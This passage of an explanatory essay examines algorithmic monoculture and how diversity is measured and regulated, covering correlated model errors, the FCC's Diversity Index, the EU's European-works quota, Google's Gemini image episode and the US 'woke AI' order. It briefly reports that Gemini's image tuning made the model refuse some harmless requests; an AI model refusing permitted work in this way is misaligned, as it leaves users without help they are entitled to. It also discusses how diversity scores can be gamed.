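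When systems vote, the cause of a shared failure doesn't affect the result. If three systems all fail because a question is hard, the majority is still wrong. Knight and Leveson tested joint failures without adjusting for difficulty for much the same reason. Adjusting for difficulty matters when someone wants to know whether a different model would do better.

### When every firm uses the best algorithm

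Monoculture can be harmful even if the shared system is better than what it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that each firm can have good reason to adopt a more accurate shared algorithm, even though all of them end up worse off when they all do.

A small example shows how. Two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 1 and 0, and a coin toss decides which firm chooses first. Each firm has a recruiter who ranks the candidates correctly 80% of the time and in reverse order otherwise, and the recruiters err independently. An algorithm that both firms can use gets the order right 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires:

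| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 5.14 | 4.77 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 5.77 | 5.00 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each averages 5.00, compared with 5.14 when both use their recruiters. If the algorithm ranks the best candidate last, neither firm hires that candidate, whereas a second recruiter would usually notice the first one's mistake.

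The loss in this example is under 3%, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models. The effects on individuals can be larger. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms ranked applicants independently at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none.

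Some of those applicants may be unsuitable, and an interview may not lead to a job. In a second simulation, each firm hired one person. The people who got jobs did best when all firms used the same model, because the applicants it ranked highly received many offers and could choose among them. Firms did worst in this case, because the strongest applicants were less likely to be hired. Firms did best when they used the latest model from each AI company. They did less well with a more varied random mix, so the models' accuracy mattered more than their diversity.

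### Counting companies, and disagreeing by getting worse

The easiest way to measure diversity among systems is to count the companies that supply them, but this count doesn't show whether their products share a base model or training data. Kim and colleagues found that text-unicorn, from Google, and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. A hospital that bought both would have practically no protection from shared errors, despite using two suppliers.

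Measuring disagreement directly would catch this pair, but a developer can increase disagreement by making a system worse. If a coin toss replaces one of the three independent systems in the voting example, average disagreement between pairs rises from 18% to 39%, and the majority is wrong 10% of the time instead of 2.8%. Davey and colleagues found that only eight of their 253 pairs of models were as varied as pairs of people, and each of the eight included a tiny model that produced gibberish in languages other than English. Similarly, in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), honest agents' errors were negatively correlated (−0.33) with those of agents instructed to bet against the truth.

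Adjusting for accuracy, as CAPA does, doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a model is right on 90% of four-option questions, and a copy of it is changed so that it guesses at random on half of the questions. The copy's accuracy falls to 57.5%, and its CAPA with the original falls from 1 to 0.20. By this score the two are nearly independent, although the copy has no knowledge that the original lacks. CAPA was designed to compare existing models, and it would need a separate accuracy requirement if it were used as a target.

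Diversity doesn't have to reduce accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. Developers often don't find these models through ordinary training unless they look for them.

### What a usable measure would test

A better measure would be based on the harm it is meant to prevent. When systems vote, it would record how often most of them are wrong together and whether adding another system reduces that rate. A coin toss and the half-random copy would both fail this test. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) applies the same idea to software, checking whether programs from 12 models fail together instead of how different their code looks. Where one failure is enough to cause harm, the measure should be how often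 at least one system fails, which more diversity may increase.

For averaged forecasts, one can convert the correlation between errors into a number of independent forecasters. If $N$ equally accurate forecasters have an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* reports a correlation of about 0.68 between agents running the same model, so ten of them are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a thousand would be equivalent to less than 1.5.

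Open-ended answers can't be marked right or wrong, so a measure for them has to rely on similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend checking any such measure against human judgements and comparing models with people who answered the same prompts. Jo and colleagues add that researchers should include a wide range of models and questions, decide beforehand which kinds of agreement they consider innocent, and report whether their conclusion changes under other reasonable baselines.

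The tests also have to cover many cases, including unusual ones, because shared faults can be rare. All 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment had each passed 200 tests. In the million tests that followed, 23 of them failed on fewer than one in a thousand.

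## Diversity targets in law and company policy

Governments wrote measures of diversity into rules long before chatbots existed, and courts and statisticians have since examined how well some of those measures worked. The clearest example of a numerical index comes from American broadcasting.

### An index of viewpoints

In 2003, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio and television stations, rewrote its limits on how many news outlets one company could own in a city. Since the 1970s, it had banned companies from owning a daily newspaper and a television station in the same community. In the FCC's *Broadcast Ownership Rules, Report and Order*, the majority argued that the existing limits gave too little weight to cable and ignored what the Internet added to diversity. They wanted to restrict mergers only in places where people would be left with too few viewpoints,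 so they devised a Diversity Index to identify those places.

The index adapts a formula that antitrust officials use to judge mergers. It adds up the squares of the owners' market shares $s_i$, measured in percent:

$$I = \sum_i s_i^2$$

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, ten equal owners give a score of 1,000 and five give 2,000, so a higher score means less diversity. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the effective number of owners, which is the Hill number of order 2. If owners with percentage shares $a$ and $b$ merge, the score rises by $(a+b)^2-a^2-b^2=2ab$.

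The hard part was defining a share of viewpoints. The FCC gave each kind of media a weight based on a survey of where people get their news: 33.8% for broadcast television, 24.9% for radio, 20.2% for daily newspapers, 12.5% for the Internet and 8.6% for weekly newspapers. It then divided each weight equally among the outlets of that kind. New York had 23 television stations, so each received about 1.5% of the city's total. ABC owned one of them and four radio stations, which gave it a share of about 3.1% and added just under 10 points to New York's score.

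Because of the equal division, a television station run by Dutchess Community College counted for as much as ABC's, and for slightly more than the New York Times Company, which received 1.4% for the country's third-largest newspaper and a radio station together. According to Consumer Reports' *FCC Media Ownership Analysis Fundamentally Flawed*, the index treated New York as if it had 27 equal-sized competitors. The Consumer Federation of America's *Abracadabra! Hocus-Pocus! Making Media Market Power Disappear With the FCC's Diversity Index* (2003) made a similar complaint, and a dissenting FCC commissioner predicted that experts would find the order full of contradictions and "outcome-driven thinking".

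The FCC justified ignoring audience size by arguing that stations can easily change what they broadcast, so their current audience is a poor guide to their future importance. It also worried that measuring the audience for news would require government officials to decide which programmes count as news, which might be unconstitutional.

### What the court rejected

In June 2004, a federal appeals court ruled on the new limits in *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC*. The judges accepted squared shares as a starting point and agreed that the FCC could drop its ban on owning a newspaper and a television station together. They objected to the numbers the FCC put into the formula and to how it turned the results into rules.

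The FCC had left out cable because people who said they got local news from cable often seemed to mean ordinary broadcast stations they received through cable. The judges saw the same problem with the Internet, since most local news sites belonged to newspapers and television stations that the index already counted. Leaving out the Internet would increase each of the other weights by a seventh, so a merger between any two of the remaining outlets would raise the score by about 31% more than with the Internet included.

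The judges called the results of equal division absurd. They also thought the FCC could have asked people where they got their news, as its own survey had, and so avoided deciding what counts as news.

The final problem was that the limits didn't follow from the scores. In medium-sized cities, the FCC would let one company own a newspaper, a television station and half of the radio stations that a single owner could normally hold. It would not let a company own a newspaper and two television stations. The table shows how much each combination raised the average score:

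| Television stations in the city | Newspaper, one television station and radio (permitted) | Newspaper and two television stations (forbidden) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 393 | 376 |
| 6 | 340 | 357 |
| 7 | 247 | 242 |
| 8 | 314 | 308 |

In three of the four rows, the FCC permitted the combination that did more damage by the FCC's own measure. The court sent the limits back to the FCC for a better justification. The Congressional Research Service (2004) noted in August that the new rules had never gone into effect.

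Better data would have fixed the problem with the community college, but the index would still have counted owners instead of viewpoints, so ten owners who all agreed would have scored as very diverse. The evidence on whether owners determine viewpoints was mixed. One study of ten pairs of newspapers and television stations, each pair under common ownership, found that half of the pairs covered the 2000 presidential campaign with noticeably different slants, though the study had no comparison group. Other research found that owners influence what their journalists report.

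The rules were also cruder than the index behind them, because they depended only on the number of television stations. Some combinations of different kinds of media were forbidden in a city with eight stations, but a ninth station would have removed all of these limits, even if it showed only home shopping. Companies would have found this hard to exploit because broadcast licences are scarce, but an AI developer can easily produce extra items to raise a count.

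### Thirty per cent European

The European Union uses a much simpler number. Its Audiovisual Media Services Directive, revised in 2018, requires at least 30% of the works in an on-demand catalogue to be European, and the service has to display them prominently. Services with few customers or low revenue are exempt, and governments can exempt others if the rule makes no sense for their theme. All but one member state had written the revised directive fully into national law by 2024, according to ERGA (2024), a group of European media regulators.

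Whether services comply depends on who does the counting. The European Commission's *Application of Articles 13, 16 and 17 of Directive 2010/13/EU* (2024) compares what member states reported for 2020 and 2021 with what an independent study found:

| Share of works | Member states' reports | Independent study |
|---|---|---|
| European works in on-demand catalogues | 63–64% | 35% |
| European works on television channels | 68–69% | 38% |
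| Independent European productions on television channels | 41% | under 3% |

The two columns aren't fully comparable, because the study covered on-demand catalogues in early 2023 in fewer countries, and people define "independent" in different ways. The European Commission's *Detailed reporting on the application of Articles 13, 16 and 17* (2024) also shows that for 2021, member states reported figures for only 37% of the non-exempt on-demand services, and these tended to be smaller local ones. Services that already show mostly local works probably account for much of the difference between the columns.

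Even the independent average can't show whether individual services comply. Grece and Tran, in *Promotion of European works*, sorted almost 1,200 catalogues by their share of European works in February 2025. The average share was above 30%, but about 46% of the catalogues had 30% or less. Some of those services are presumably exempt. In the Commission's figures, Disney+ had 12% in Italy and Ireland, while the art-house service Mubi had over 60%.

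The Society of Audiovisual Authors' *From 1989 Television Without Frontiers to 2026 AVMS Directive* (2026) argues that because the average share is about 32%, most services must be treating the minimum as a maximum. A company that would rather show other works does have a reason to stop at the minimum, just as a trained policy's entropy tends to settle at the floor set for it. But only about a fifth of the catalogues have shares between 30% and 40%, and the average falls in that range because very high and very low shares offset each other. The society wants to raise the minimum to 40%. Amazon and other companies oppose a higher quota, which Amazon says would make it harder for new services to enter the market and would burden small countries that produce few films.

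### What the quota counts

A film counts as one title, and so does a whole season of a series. A service with 700 American seasons of ten episodes each and 300 European films therefore meets the quota exactly, although only about 4% of the things a subscriber can play are European. In real catalogues, Europeans also made a larger share of the films (34%) than of the seasons (25%), and films make up 85% of entries, according to Grece's *Film and TV content in TVOD, SVOD and FOD catalogues* (2025). But series account for 78% of subscribers' viewing time, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *TV and SVOD series get more viewing time on SVOD* (2025).

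On four large services in nine countries, European films made up about 32% of both the catalogue and the time spent watching films. European series' share of viewing was also close to their share of the catalogue. Relative to what was available, viewers favoured films from their own country, which made up 7% of the catalogue and 11% of film viewing, over films from other EU countries, which made up 16% of the catalogue but only 11% of viewing. These figures do not measure what people would have watched without the quota.

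The quota also measures the share of one category rather than diversity. A catalogue with equal numbers of works from Europe, the United States, India and Japan falls short of the 30% minimum because only 25% of it is European. One with 30% French and 70% American works passes. The effective number of regions at order 2 is four for the first catalogue and about 1.7 for the second. Legislators may have good cultural reasons to favour European works, but the rule is a poor model for a developer who wants to make a chatbot's answers more varied.

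In Advanced Television's *Global streaming alliance calls for proportionate EU audiovisual rule* (2026), an alliance that includes the anime service Crunchyroll argues that uniform quotas penalise services that specialise in a theme. Requiring the same mixture from every service makes each catalogue more varied but the services more alike. The alliance wants governments to apply the existing exemptions more consistently, not to abolish the rule.

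The European Commission is reviewing the directive and must publish its evaluation by December 19, 2026 (European Commission, 2025). The European Media Board has asked for a revision that would keep protecting cultural diversity as the industry changes (*The Media Board presents its suggestions for a revision of the AVMSD*, 2026).

### Google's picture of a range of people

In February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot, then stopped the feature from producing pictures of people about three weeks later. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) reported complaints that the feature misrepresented the race of historical figures.

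Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as requests about a particular historical setting. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and it refused some harmless requests.

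Raghavan doesn't explain what the tuning consisted of or whether Google scored the result. Variety is useful when a user requests football players, because the request leaves ethnicity open, but a request for medieval Vikings mostly determines it. A company that measures only how varied the people in its images are, averaged over all requests, would count a varied set of Vikings as a success. It also needs a quality gate that checks whether each image fits the request. The gate would not determine which population the football players should match, and distributional pluralism raises the same question about opinions.

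### The American procurement order

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Donald Trump signed in July 2025, treats such adjustments as a danger. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

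The order's first example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, which the order attributes to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy. The example closely resembles the Gemini case, but Raghavan says that Google meant to show a range of people and never meant to produce inaccurate historical images. Google's intent matters because the neutrality principle covers only what developers do intentionally.

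Supporters of the order have a reasonable case. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents it as protection against models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology, and the historical images were inaccurate. The government is also acting as a customer, since the order does not apply to private purchases. Vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the instructions they give their models.

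Critics can answer that the order itself isn't neutral. DEI is the only ideology it names, and its definition of DEI includes the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model that accurately summarised research on unconscious bias could satisfy the first principle and still look suspicious under the second. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reported that Trump said at the signing that Americans don't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. A vendor that could lose a contract and have to pay for removing its model has a reason to avoid whatever the administration dislikes, even where the order permits it.

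If a model trained on old photographs draws nearly every doctor as a white man, the developer makes a judgement whether they correct this or leave it alone, and that would be true under any administration. The order counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation" as DEI, so it treats the uncorrected output as neutral. That would be right if the training data matched reality, but often it doesn't.

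The guidance that followed is much milder than the debate about it. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, training materials for users, and a way to report biased outputs. Agencies may ask for more, such as the results of the vendor's own bias tests, but the guidance sets no minimum score for models. It also repeats the order's neutrality principle without the reference to DEI. Kraus's *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump's 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025) describes the guidance as a set of transparency requirements. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) compares it to how the government would handle any high-risk contract, and notes that agencies should also apply it to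 image tools.

Agencies had until March 2026 to change their purchasing policies. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions for including the two principles in all its new requests and orders for language models. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the Office of Management and Budget extends it, so it will probably affect companies mainly through the paperwork for new contracts.

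### Principles without numbers

The *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, a voluntary guide published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in July 2024, groups homogenisation with harmful bias as one of 12 risks of generative AI, because outputs that are too uniform can lead to bad decisions. It also mentions algorithmic monoculture as a risk that arises beyond any single system. One of its suggestions is to check that training data isn't too homogeneous or too dependent on AI-generated text. But it gives no threshold for "too homogeneous", so two companies could follow the suggestion and reach opposite conclusions about the same data.

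Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models treats pluralism as part of good character. The company wants Claude to act, where feasible, in ways that people with very different worldviews could accept, and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. It also wants Claude to help people reason for themselves, partly because a system that talks to so many people could make their opinions more alike. The constitution sets no measurable target for these aims. Claude could arguably meet them all while giving every user the same balanced summary of a debate, even though those answers would count as identical on a diversity measure.

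### Choosing an instrument

A government or company that wants more diversity from AI could borrow any of these approaches, or have an auditor run tests that developers don't see in advance.

| Instrument | Easiest way to game it | Who decides which differences count |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical target | Add items that raise the score and have no other use | Whoever chooses the categories and weights |
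| Floor | Meet it with the cheapest items that qualify | Whoever defines what qualifies |
| Reporting duty | Choose flattering tests, or report only the good cases | Mostly the company that reports |
| Audit with undisclosed tests | Infer the tests from past results | The auditor |
| Principle left to judgement | Describe existing behaviour as compliance | The company, and the model in each conversation |

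A target that rewards every increase is the riskiest choice for AI, because a developer can train a system directly on a published formula. A minimum requirement limits the damage from a bad formula, and it suits cases where officials can define what qualifies and easily check it. Officials can look up a film's country of production, but to enforce a minimum on a chatbot's answers, a regulator would need a person or a model to judge whether two answers differ.

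Reporting avoids that problem by leaving the choice of measure open, but this can make reports hard to compare. In the European figures, the official reports gave nearly twice the share that independent researchers found, and nobody had to lie to produce that gap. If buyers want comparable reports, they have to specify the questions, the number of answers per question and the way of counting, which also tells companies what to train for.

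Undisclosed tests are the best protection against this. In the experiment where a judge's opinion served as the reward, most of the loss of diversity showed up only with a held-out judge. The audit also has to be large. If a model fails on one request in a thousand, 200 random tests have only an 18% chance of including a failure, while 3,000 have a 95% chance. Auditors also need to replace their questions regularly, because each published result gives developers a hint about the questions used.

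The FCC's experience shows that keeping a diversity measure secret can hide its flaws. The FCC announced that it might create a new measure but adopted its index without first publishing it for comment. The court called this notice questionable, and outsiders found the community college problem only once they could see the calculations. An auditor could reduce this risk by publishing its definition of diversity, its scoring method and some old questions, while keeping only the current questions secret. People could then debate which differences should count without learning how to pass the audit.

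A principle is the hardest instrument to enforce, but it can be applied to cases that nobody foresaw. Someone who understands why users want a range of football players will not apply the same rule to Vikings. This advantage shrinks if a company trains its model on another model's grades of how well answers follow the principle, because those grades are a proxy like any other. Principles therefore work best when people also examine the model's answers and can revise a principle's wording when it leads to bad results.

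Governments and companies now apply each of these instruments to one product at a time. If all vendors adjust their models to pass the same neutrality test, the models may give more similar answers, and correlated errors could become more common. A large customer that buys from several vendors, such as the US government, could check for this by asking all of their models the same questions and counting how often the models fail on the same ones.
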